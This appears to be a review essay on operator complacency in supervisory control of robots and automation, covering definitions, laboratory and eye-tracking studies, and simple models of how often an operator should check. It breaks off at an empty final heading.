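# Operator complacency in supervised robot systems: the evidence across operators and the problem of measuring it in one person

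## What operator complacency is and how robots are supervised

Operator complacency is the tendency of people who supervise reliable automated machines to check them less than the work requires, and so to miss some of the machines' failures or catch them late. The idea comes from aviation, where pilots came to spend much of a flight watching an autopilot. Robots now put other workers in a similar position. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. One or more machines act by themselves, while a person, the operator, monitors them, gives them instructions and intervenes when needed.

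The Employee Benefit News article *Delivery robot operators are also working from home*, for example, describes a fleet supervisor who worked five days a week from his San Francisco apartment, watching sidewalk delivery robots 350 miles away in Los Angeles. The robots drove themselves from a dispatch centre to restaurants and on to customers' homes. When one got stuck, most often at construction work or a torn-up sidewalk, it alerted him or a colleague, who looked through its camera and guided it round the obstacle with a keyboard.

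An interview study with fifteen people from the industry, *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), describes the rest of the operator's desk. The operator sees a map, video from several cameras, and each robot's speed, location and battery level, and has a headset for talking to people on the street. One interviewee said he could read the robots' statuses at a glance, with green for online. He guessed that one person usually handles about three robots, and about seven at the more advanced companies. Another said his company wanted one operator to handle 10 to 100 tasks at once. These are individual impressions, but both suggest that the industry wants each operator to handle more at once.

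Operators leave behind mostly a record of their commands. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Their screen had four panels: a task list with an emergency stop, a 3D map, the camera feeds, and a panel for network status and errors. For each run, the researchers stored when the participant stepped in and which waypoint (a spot on the map for the robot to drive to) they chose. Data that a system records automatically during work is called telemetry, and the part that covers the operator's actions at the interface is the interaction log.

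That log doesn't record where an operator looks, so one who studied the map for ten minutes and rightly found nothing wrong produces the same empty file as one who spent the ten minutes reading the news. An eye tracker supplies some of the missing information. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded where people looked while watching two robots on six video streams, and matched each shift of gaze to what the robots were doing then. They warn that eye tracking alone cannot determine why a person's gaze moved.

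### What counts as complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, gives a widely used working definition of complacency. A person is complacent when they monitor an automated system less often than some standard or optimum, and the performance of the whole system suffers in a way that an observer can see.

The second part makes complacency a comparison. Whether ten looks an hour is too few depends on how many the job needs, and researchers dispute how to set that number. Timing has the same problem, as the tunnel experiment shows. Jiang and colleagues set a reference moment for each tunnel, when the robot had reached a planned failure point and stayed stuck for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants. The researchers suggest that people who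 knew the robot gave it more time to free itself. If so, they stepped in later because they understood the machine, not because they neglected it. The evidence is thin, since only five participants counted as experienced and the reported statistics appear to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would overstate the certainty. Still, a patient expert and an inattentive one could step in at the same moment, so timing alone would not distinguish them.

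The third part of the definition requires that harm follow from the operator's behaviour. Read strictly, this means that an operator who hardly looks at the screen is not complacent on a day when nothing fails, but would be complacent for doing the same on a day with a failure. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to avoid labelling harmless habits, but awkward for an employer who wants a warning before the harm. The employer has to measure the drop in checking and treat it as a sign that the operator would miss failures.

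An older definition, which analysts used to classify pilots' incident reports, describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that rests on an unjustified assumption that all is well and may lead to a lapse of vigilance. An investigator who uses it has to infer a feeling, usually after the event, whereas the three-part definition lets the investigator count how often the operator looks and how many failures the operator misses. The older wording also implies laziness, which the newer wording does not. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded instead that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

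Researchers have not agreed on one definition of complacency, so two studies of it may have measured different things, for instance how often operators checked in one and their attitudes in the other.

### Three ways to supervise a robot

Under direct remote control, which the industry calls tele-driving, the operator watches through the robot's cameras and steers it with a joystick, keyboard or wheel. Companies differ on whether they allow it. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told the same office that its remote specialists can only give information or advice.

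An operator who is steering a robot has less automation to neglect, but can still neglect the equipment that connects them to the street. Grimberg, Boker and Lanir (2024), in *Interviewing stakeholders on the teleoperation of last-mile delivery robots*, report that an operator may mistake a lost video feed for a scene in which nothing is changing. Complacency here would mean relying on the picture without checking that it is live. The rest of the fleet may also go unwatched while the operator drives one robot out of a pothole.

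In continuous monitoring, the robots drive themselves and the operator has to notice trouble unprompted. Some control centres give this work to an observer who cannot intervene, with an operator and a shift manager above. In others, one person both watches and intervenes. Complacency takes its classic form in this kind of work. When a robot has run well for weeks, the operator glances at it every few minutes, and later only every quarter of an hour, so a failure can go unseen for as long as the gap between glances. The danger comes from automation failures, which are events that the automation should have handled or reported but did not. If the robot's software flags a problem, the operator will probably learn of it even after not looking for a long time.

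Other operators only answer requests for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote robotaxi staff, about 70 on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer specific questions from the car's software, which can use or reject the answer. For delivery robots, Grimberg and colleagues sorted the requests into three groups: permission to proceed at a crossing or another preset point, help for a stuck robot, and trouble with the signal.

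If an operator's job does not include checking on robots between calls, the operator can be complacent only during a call. When a robot fails to detect that it needs help and sends no request, the fault lies in the system's design. During a call, an operator who has seen two hundred crossings where the road was clear may press "go" after looking only at the front camera, without opening the side views.

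An error of this general kind is on record, though its cause is unclear. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Careless checking could explain the operator's error, but so could an honest misreading or an outdated picture. Markey's office also asked whether a slow connection had played a part.

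A delivery-robot operator may do all three kinds of work within an hour. This matters for measurement because an interaction log with few entries is normal for someone who is waiting for calls or monitoring well, but would be strange for someone who is supposed to be driving.

### States that resemble complacency

Suppose an operator supervises seven delivery robots, and company rules require checking each camera every five minutes. One robot stops in the middle of a crossing, but its status tile stays green, and the operator sends the first command long after a scheduled check would have revealed the problem. This is complacency if the operator had not opened that camera for half an hour because the robot had given no trouble all month, but the same delay could have several other explanations.

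Automation bias occurs when a person uses an automated recommendation in place of their own search for information. For example, the monitoring software might label a robot's stop "waiting for traffic", and the operator might accept the label without opening the camera. Parasuraman and Manzey describe the resulting errors as omission, where the person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, and commission, where the person acts on wrong advice. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. An operator who relies on a green status tile instead of checking the camera is arguably showing both.

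The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, with or without automation. Unlike a complacent operator, who does not look, an operator with a vigilance decrement opens the camera on schedule but by the third hour no longer notices that the robot is in the wrong place. A guard watching an ordinary security camera would have the same trouble.

Fatigue is a more general loss of capacity than complacency, and it follows long work or poor sleep. A tired operator misses the stopped robot, but also steers clumsily and answers calls slowly. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* said that a driver can work for twelve hours with a good interface but is mentally exhausted after four with a bad one. An operator can be complacent without being tired, even in the first ten minutes of a shift.

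Distraction means that something else has taken the operator's attention. For example, the operator may be on the headset with a customer whose robot will not open its lid, and will go back to checking when the conversation ends. Distraction is hard to tell from complacency when the interruptions never stop. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, describe how supervisors divide limited attention among robots and must make a fresh effort at every switch to work out what the next robot is doing. An overloaded supervisor has to neglect something. One sensible test is whether the operator would have neglected an unreliable robot just as readily. If so, workload explains the lapse better than complacency does.

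Trust is an attitude, the belief that the robot will do its job. It can lead an operator to check the robot less, but it doesn't have to. For example, an operator may call a robot completely dependable and still check its camera feed every five minutes.

Operators can also take shortcuts without being complacent. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* complained of operators who send a technician too quickly instead of finishing the troubleshooting script. These operators are skipping steps without relying too much on the robot.

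### Operators on average and one operator on one shift

Experiments can show what is true of operators on average. A researcher gives some people highly reliable automation and others less reliable automation, then compares their detection rates, meaning the share of automation failures each person notices in time. Someone who encounters twenty failures and catches fifteen has a detection rate of 75 percent. With enough participants, the average can be quite precise even if each person's score is rough.

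The other question is what anyone can know about one operator during a shift, early enough to act on it. Even if people who work with reliable robots miss more failures on average, some of them may still be checking well. One operator's detection rate over one shift rests on very few events. With two failures, it can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The company also needs an independent record of failures, because a failure that the operator missed and that had no consequences may never enter the log.

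A company might instead try to infer complacency from telemetry and send a warning when an operator's behaviour looks wrong. Some warnings will be false alarms, sent when the operator is not complacent. How much these false alarms matter depends on the base rate, which is how common complacency is among the cases examined.

In a hypothetical example, a company examines 1,000 hours of operators' work. The operator is complacent in 50 of them, a base rate of 5 percent. The company's method flags 80 percent of the complacent hours and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. That gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so about 30 percent of the warnings are correct. With a base rate of 1 percent, the same method gives 8 correct warnings and 99 false alarms, so about 7 percent of the warnings are correct.

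In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of complacent hours that the method flags and f the share of other hours that it flags, the proportion of warnings that are right is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

When b is small, the share of warnings that are right depends mainly on f. At a base rate of 1 percent, at least half the warnings would be right only if the method in this example wrongly flagged no more than about 0.8 percent of the hours in which the operator was checking properly.

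## Laboratory experiments on missed automation failures

In laboratory experiments, people miss many failures of automation that has been working steadily, but mostly when they are also doing other work. A low detection rate doesn't by itself show complacency, because people also miss things on screens when no automation is involved. Researchers need to compare that rate with a baseline, such as the detection rate when people do the same job by hand. Some of the best-known experiments lack that comparison, which makes them harder to interpret.

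### Steady automation and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants had three tasks at once. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

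The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the automation caught, which was about 88 percent at the high setting and a little over half at the low setting. Some participants had the same setting throughout, while for others it switched every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation detected 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82 percent for those with variable automation. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

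The experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, so it does not show that good automation makes people careless. Some people in the constant group had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, which gave them good reason to keep checking. The difference seems to depend on whether the routine behaved the same way from one block to the next. People may form a checking habit early in the session and revise it only when something changes. Alternatively, the changes in the automation may themselves have drawn attention to the system display. The detection rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

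In the other experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation. They caught nearly every failure, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This rules out the explanation that the malfunctions were simply too hard to see. It also supports the view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency depends on competing manual work.

If the result carries over to robots, an operator who only has to watch four delivery robots should catch most of their failures, at least for the first half-hour. The same operator would be more likely to miss failures while steering a fifth robot round a skip and talking to a customer on the headset. This extrapolates from a flight task, though, and the original result doesn't show how often participants should have checked the automation, given that they also had to handle the tracking and fuel tasks.

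### When the automation fails only once or twice

An automatic routine that missed an eighth of all malfunctions would soon be taken out of service, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a harder and more realistic case in which the automation failed only once, either early or late in the session. Among people who also had manual tasks, fewer caught the failure when it came late. This points to a vigilance decrement as well as complacency.

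A driving experiment from the 1990s also used a single emergency. Twenty people drove an ordinary car and an automated one in a simulator. The automated car belonged to an imagined highway system in which computers control speed and cars travel in close platoons. At one point the automation failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 0.1 metres behind the car in front. Only half of the participants did. Measurements and ratings showed lower activation and less mental effort during automated than manual driving.

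The figure of one half is imprecise, since with ten people out of twenty the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27 and 73 percent. It also counts people who acted rather than people who noticed. Some of those who did nothing may have seen the gap closing and believed that the system would hold it, since they had just been driving a quarter of a second behind another car on purpose. Participants rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the test, so as a group they were not unaware of the danger. The difference matters a good deal for robot operators, because someone who didn't see the failure needs a better display or a reason to look, while someone who saw it and waited needs to know what the machine can't do.

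The main contrary result comes from Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. They expected to find complacency but mostly didn't. Forty students with no training in air traffic control spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen that showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which required constantly comparing the numbers beside each one. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The researchers told these students that the aid would occasionally miss a pair and that they were the backup.

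The aid missed two pairs, one in the first half-hour and one in the last. All 20 students who used the aid and all 20 who worked without one noticed the first pair. Fifteen of the aided students and 16 of the unaided students noticed the second. That looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, which affected both groups about equally.

When the aid first failed, however, the students who relied on it took 28 seconds on average to notice the pair, and a few took much longer, while the others averaged 14 seconds. On the second failure the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference too small to mean anything. Perhaps the students trusted the aid until they saw it fail and then went back to searching for themselves. The extra 14 seconds on the first failure might matter more to a real controller or robot operator than the detection rate.

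The flight experiment produced a large effect and the radar experiment almost none, probably because the students in the radar experiment had no other job competing with the search. They also had to look for three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude, but these appeared in the labels they were already reading, so one scan covered both. They never missed the Xs and didn't become slower at finding them, so they evidently kept scanning. This fits the finding of Parasuraman and colleagues that people with only one task monitored well. The automation's reliability can't explain the difference between the experiments, because the radar aid announced 22 of the 24 same-altitude pairs that occurred in two hours, or 92 percent, which is close to the high setting in the flight study.

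The radar experiment was also small. A rough calculation from its counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true differences compatible with the data) from about 16 percentage points worse with the aid to about 11 points better. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest amount of complacency, but not a gap of nearly 50 points like the one in the flight simulation.

### Practice and expertise

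*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice does not eliminate complacency, though participants in these experiments practised for an hour at most. In one such experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training on the automation before a flight simulation with several windows, and tested each amount of training with different levels of automation reliability.

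An hour is a short time to learn a job, so these studies cannot show what a year of work would do. Practice might not help, because people who practise with automation that nearly always works learn, correctly, that it nearly always works. Training that includes deliberate automation failures is a different treatment, and its results need separate consideration.

Studies of pilots and air traffic controllers are more informative here because these professionals have had years of practice. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) asked experienced controllers to look for conflicts between aircraft with and without an automated aid. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the aid, and recordings of their eye movements suggested why.

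This comparison is similar to the one Thackray and Touchstone made with students, but it had the opposite result. The controllers in the later experiment had more duties than the students, including communication as well as searching for conflicts, so the contrast again suggests that competing work matters more than experience. The two experiments also differed in their equipment, traffic and kind of failure, so this isn't a clean test.

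A controller may catch far more conflicts than a student under any conditions and still do worse when an aid takes over the search. The evidence supports only the conclusion that expertise does not remove this loss, so an employer can't assume that assigning the most experienced person to the most reliable robots solves the problem.

### Supervising robots with a software assistant

The US Army has run experiments closer to robot work with RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a group of vehicles and suggests what they should do. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had participants supervise a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle in a simulated town. When a possible danger appeared on the map, RoboLeader proposed a detour and the participant accepted or rejected it.

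Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour. Each mission included six proposed detours, of which four were right and two were wrong. All participants received the information they needed to reject the wrong ones in messages from a commander, some of which said that a danger on the map had cleared and the original road was safe. A message arrived roughly every 30 seconds, and many were meant for other units. Participants also had to search the camera feeds for armed enemies and answer questions about the situation during the missions.

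Sixty people, with an average age of 21, finished the first experiment. The researchers divided them into three groups of 20 that differed only in what RoboLeader told them:

| What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| The proposed detour only | 3.25 |
| The detour and the reason for it | 1.14 |
| The detour, the reason and the age of the information | 2.65 |

When RoboLeader gave no reason, participants accepted more than half of the bad detours, about as many as if they had tossed a coin. When it gave one, they accepted about a fifth. The reason probably helped because it gave people something specific to check. For example, if RoboLeader proposes a detour because of fog, an operator who has just read that the fog has cleared can spot the contradiction. Adding the age of the information undid much of the gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra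 detail was ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. An operator who learns that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether that is too old.

The researchers call these acceptances complacent behaviour but also say they are measuring automation bias. The second label fits better, because participants were approving RoboLeader's proposals rather than failing to monitor it. A participant who was busy with the cameras and missed the commander's message would also accept the detour, but more because of overload than reliance. The researchers recorded decision times to help distinguish careless acceptances from honest mistakes, but overall times at the bad detours did not differ reliably between the groups. The experiment shows that the wording of a proposal can change the error rate by a factor of almost three, but it can't show how many errors the agent caused, since nobody did the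 task without RoboLeader.

Even that result depended on the setting. In a second experiment, the map also showed possible dangers on the proposed detour. With this extra information, the reasons made little difference to how often participants accepted bad advice. Differences between individual participants mattered more. Robots' explanations of their requests are therefore likely to help most where operators can see little for themselves.

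Three of the 76 people who signed up for the first experiment fell asleep during the session. That is a small number and isn't evidence about RoboLeader, but it is a reminder that supervision can also go wrong when too little is happening. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*. Their participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and needed to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

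On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the session. Even among the five best performers, four were distracted for more than a third of it. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session and scored only 1 percent below the best. He turned his attention back to the vehicles at intervals and noticed what he needed to.

In the flight simulation, competing tasks made people miss failures. Here, people with almost no tasks also let their attention drift, yet some of them still did well. The difference may lie in how long a problem can wait. If a vehicle can idle for several minutes without harm, an operator who looks up every few minutes loses nothing, but a robot that has stopped on a level crossing needs help sooner. The result also suggests that time spent looking elsewhere is not a reliable measure of missed failures.

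### Watching a partly automated car

A partly automated car steers and keeps its speed, but the driver has to watch continuously for anything the car can't detect. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested how long people can keep this up. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 22 young adults sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections, which the automation could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start, and tended to react more slowly.

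Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) presents a follow-up by the same researchers on whether drivers' performance declines because they are bored or because the task tires them. Sixty licensed drivers, averaging just under 20 years old, took a 40-minute drive through simulated fog. A stopped car appeared at the roadside every two seconds for some drivers and every four seconds for others, and stayed visible for about a third of a second. Drivers had to report the roughly one in 19 cars that stuck out about 40 centimetres into the lane. For half of the drivers, the cars alternated between left and right, so they knew where to look next.

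Drivers detected a larger share of hazards when cars came at the slower rate, and also when they knew which side to watch. If boredom were causing the misses, the drivers with more to inspect should have done better. Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, and then did not change significantly. The drivers also found the task stressful and demanding. The researchers concluded that overload was a more likely cause than boredom. If so, detection should have declined more steeply over time in the harder conditions. The average drop was larger in the hardest condition (20 percent) than in the easiest (6 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

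Part of the decline may have come from people becoming less willing to press the button. During practice one stopped car in ten was dangerous, so people may have pressed freely at first and less freely once they realised that dangerous cars had become rarer. False alarms fell along with correct detections, which is consistent with this explanation. But the drivers also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, according to a measure that separates this ability from readiness to press.

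These are some of the clearest data on monitoring a vehicle, but they are evidence of a vigilance decrement more than of complacency. The participants were looking at the road and had no phone or passenger to distract them. Neither experiment varied the car's reliability or included people driving by hand, so neither can show that trust in the automation caused the misses. The researchers also make this distinction, treating drivers who become complacent and stop watching as an additional problem. Shorter monitoring periods might help robot operators with a vigilance decrement but do nothing for an operator who has decided that the robots don't need watching.

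### More automation and worse failures

In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to examine whether giving more of the work to a machine makes its failures harder to handle. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, or how much of the job it took over, from gathering and analysing information up to choosing and carrying out an action.

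In the experiments, people with more automation performed better and had less work as long as everything functioned, but they performed worse when the automation failed and knew less about what was going on. These problems were most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. In a robot control room, the first kind of system would highlight a stationary robot, while the second would diagnose the stop and pick a way round it. With the first, the operator still has to look at the scene to work out what to do.

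In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off in data from professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear control room, a setting much closer to real work. They did not find the expected pattern, in which more automation improves routine work but worsens the handling of failures.

The null result deserves to be taken seriously because control-room operators work in crews, so one person may catch what another has missed. They also know the plant, follow written procedures and have alarms that do not depend on the automation in question. Students tested alone in a laboratory have none of these advantages. But realistic studies can usually recruit only a few crews, and crews and scenarios vary so much that a study could miss a real effect. The nuclear result therefore doesn't show that the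 trade-off occurs only in the laboratory, but it does mean that nobody should assume a laboratory effect will be the same size in a staffed control room.

The closer comparison for robot supervision probably depends on the company. A delivery-robot operator who works alone from home, with a screen of status tiles and few independent alarms, is more like the student. A mine or port with trained crews, shift managers and separate safety systems is more like the nuclear plant.

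### Artificial failure rates and student volunteers

Failures in these experiments are far more frequent than they would be at work, where a fleet would stop using machines that failed so often. The radar aid failed once an hour and RoboLeader about four times an hour. In the fast version of the driving follow-up, a hazard that the car couldn't detect appeared 64 times in 40 minutes, or about every 38 seconds.

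Researchers have a practical reason for making the automation fail so often. If it fails once per session, each participant supplies only one result, a detection or a miss. A study would then need about 40 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50 percent from one of 80 percent. Far fewer participants are needed if the automation fails twenty times in front of each person.

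It is unclear which way the high failure rate biases the results. People who see frequent failures have a strong reason to keep looking, so the experiments may overestimate how much an operator checks after three uneventful months. Participants in Molloy and Parasuraman's study often missed a late failure, which is consistent with this view. But frequent hazards also make the work more tiring, and in the driving follow-up people detected a smaller share of them when there was more to inspect. A real operator with one event a day would avoid that kind of fatigue but would still be bored. Extrapolating from one failure a minute to one a month cannot settle the question.

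The participants are another source of doubt. Most were students who had learned the task that day, would never do it again and stood to lose nothing if the simulated aircraft collided. Professionals know more and have more at stake, which should make them check more. However, they also have a long history of checking the machine and finding nothing wrong, which could make them check less. The studies of controllers suggest that greater knowledge and higher stakes don't fully offset this effect, but those studies are few, and they concern aircraft rather than robots.

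For robots, I would put most weight on the direction of the findings and little on the percentages.

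## How much checking is enough: models of monitoring and eye-movement tests

A person can check automation often enough and still miss a failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the laboratory experiments in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. Someone with several tasks can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal operator, who divides attention as well as anyone could, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than the ideal operator would have. Moray also allowed for the opposite fault, scepticism, in which an operator checks a good machine too much and neglects other work.

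In one version of the flight simulation, participants have ten seconds to respond to a failure before the gauge resets and the computer records a miss. Someone who glances at the gauges every ten seconds can catch every failure. Glancing every 20 seconds will catch about half, and every 30 seconds about a third, even if the person notices every failure visible when they look. People with constant automation detected roughly a third of the failures in the 1993 experiment. Whether glancing every 30 seconds is often enough depends on how much attention the tracking and fuel tasks needed in between, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

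Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word's moral tone. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor design (quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*).

### A simple standard for checking

A normative standard is the rate at which an ideal operator would check, calculated from costs and failure rates. The example below uses invented numbers.

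Suppose that each check costs c, mostly in time taken from other work. Failures arrive at random at a rate of r per minute, and each minute of undetected failure costs d. An operator who checks every T minutes spends c/T per minute on checking. Since a failure is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, it lasts T/2 minutes on average before the operator finds it, and so costs d·T/2. There are r failures per minute, so the total cost per minute is

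c/T + r·d·T/2.

Checking constantly makes the first part large, and hardly checking makes the second part large. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that c/T² = r·d/2, and the best interval is therefore

T = √(2c / (r·d)).

If c = 1, d = 2 and r = 0.01, or one failure every 100 minutes on average, the operator should check every 10 minutes. If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval is 100 minutes. It is therefore correct to check a more reliable machine less often, but when failures become 100 times rarer, checks should become only 10 times rarer.

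An operator who follows this standard perfectly can still score very badly in an experiment. Suppose a researcher counts a failure as detected only if the operator finds it within two minutes. If the standard requires a check every 10 minutes, an operator who follows it would have a detection rate of 20 percent. If it requires a check every 100 minutes, the rate would be 2 percent.

Under the same formula, an operator who checks half as often or twice as often as the ideal raises the total cost by only 25 percent. Waiting five times the ideal interval multiplies the cost by 2.6. A company that used this standard would have little reason to fault an operator whose interval was within a factor of two of the ideal.

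That tolerance is useful because companies rarely know r well. If a company has recorded five failures of some kind, the true rate could plausibly be from about a third of its estimate to more than twice it. The longest plausible value for the best interval would then be about 2.7 times the shortest.

The calculation also assumes that a check reveals every failure and that the operator can end the damage at once. Real checks are less dependable, since a robot's camera may be dirty or its picture out of date. Failures must also be rare enough that two seldom occur between checks. Finally, the calculation assumes that damage builds up evenly, which is reasonable for a delivery robot stuck on a wide pavement while the meal it carries cools, but not for one stopped on a level crossing.

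### When one failure can be catastrophic

The simplest way to represent a more dangerous failure is to raise d, the penalty for each minute a failure goes undetected. If failures occur at the rarer rate of 0.0001 per minute, raising d from 2 to 20,000 shortens the best interval between checks from 100 minutes to one minute, so even a reliable system needs frequent checks when the stakes are high enough.

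But some disasters have a deadline. Suppose that a failure does no harm for L minutes and then causes a loss of D all at once. Checking more often than every L minutes is wasteful, because a check every L minutes already catches each failure in time. If the operator checks less often, the proportion of failures caught falls to L/T, and the cost per minute becomes

c/T + r·D·(1 − L/T).

When r·D·L is greater than c, this cost rises as T grows, so the operator should check every L minutes. When r·D·L is smaller than c, the operator should not check at all. No interval in between is best. With a two-minute deadline, c = 1 and one failure per 10,000 minutes, the operator should check every two minutes if the disaster would cost more than 5,000 units, and otherwise never.

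A company might reasonably reject the second answer when the disaster is a death, since an average cost can hide a loss that nobody is willing to accept. It could instead set a maximum time that a failure may go unseen and calculate the checking interval from that. If the interval is ten seconds, the company needs an alarm or a robot that stops safely by itself, because no person can check that often for a whole shift.

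### When several robots share one operator

With several robots, checking one also delays checks on the others. If a check takes one minute and each robot needs one every 10 minutes, one operator can cover 10 robots but has no time for anything else. With 20 robots, the operator can check each one only every 20 minutes. The company has then assigned more checking than the operator has time for, and an analyst who applies the 10-minute standard will mistake this for neglect.

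Robots that fail more often should be checked more often, but the increase in checks should be smaller than the increase in failures. If all checks take the same time, the best plan is to check each robot at a rate proportional to √(r·d). For example, a robot that fails four times as often as another, with the same consequences, should get twice as many checks.

People do not seem to divide their attention this way by default. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention roughly equally among the displays throughout the experiment. Under the square-root rule, the least reliable display would get about 2.4 times as many looks as the most reliable one, if events on each display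 were equally frequent and equally serious.

By that standard, participants checked the best display too much and the worst too little. Under the same assumptions, however, equal attention raises the losses from undetected failures only about 12 percent above the minimum, so participants gave up little by dividing their attention equally, and they did not have to work out which displays were better. Foroughi and colleagues interpret the pattern as trust in the system as a whole, without separate judgements about its parts. For a robot company, this means an operator may treat a troublesome new robot much like the rest of the fleet unless someone points it out.

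Participants in this experiment also failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives the operator something to inspect, but after a miss the operator has to find the problem unprompted.

### Where people looked when they missed a failure

Eye trackers let researchers count how often operators look at a display instead of inferring it from the failures they miss. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested controllers under Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and keep clear of other aircraft. Controllers manage the flow of traffic and intervene only in a conflict, when two aircraft come too close. An automated aid failed to report one conflict, and the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it.

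That result addresses part of Moray's objection, because it links the missed conflict to reduced looking and not just to bad luck or poor eyesight. But it doesn't show that controllers who missed the conflict looked less than an ideal controller would, because their colleagues may have been checking more than the job required. Spotting the conflict could also explain some of the difference in looking, since a controller who has seen a conflict will naturally keep looking at it.

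Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tested the objection more directly by repeating the 1993 flight experiment with an eye tracker (in Vincenzi, ed., 2004, *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*). Twenty-four people took part, in four groups of six. The automation was constantly good for one group and constantly poor for another. For the other two groups it alternated between the two levels, starting with good for one and poor for the other. The researchers measured the time between looks at the engine gauges.

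The group with constantly good automation detected the fewest failures and left the longest gaps between looks. People with alternating automation did better even in the blocks when theirs was equally good, so rarer failures don't fully explain the difference. Across the data, longer gaps went with lower detection (r = −0.57) and accounted for about a third of its variation. However, the calculation used 189 measurements from only 24 people, so the measurements are not independent, and the correlation mixes differences between people with changes in each person over time.

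This looks like complacency, but the gaps in the constantly good group grew only during the first 30 minutes, then shrank and approached those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this contradicts the idea that long exposure to reliable automation makes people complacent. Trust ratings also fit their argument, since they did not differ significantly between groups. But the researchers put the power of that test at 0.3, so it would probably have missed a real difference. Participants who trusted the automation more did tend to look at the gauges less and catch fewer failures.

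Bagheri and Jamieson's evidence counts against complacency that keeps growing, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, because people may have checked too little for half an hour and then corrected themselves. The change came just after the first 30-minute session ended, when participants had to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own monitoring. Those questions may have reminded them to monitor. People in the constantly good group were not told when they missed a failure, and they tended to report the least confidence in their monitoring, perhaps because they knew that the automation sometimes failed and suspected that they were missing it.

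The replication also differed from the 1993 original in how well people with constantly poor automation did. In the original, they did about as badly as those with constantly good automation, but in the replication they did about as well as the groups whose automation alternated. Bagheri and Jamieson suspect a difference in procedure, since they couldn't obtain every detail of the original. With six people in a group, chance could also have contributed. This makes it less certain than it seemed that constant reliability, whether good or poor, is enough to harm detection.

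### Comparing people with an ideal operator

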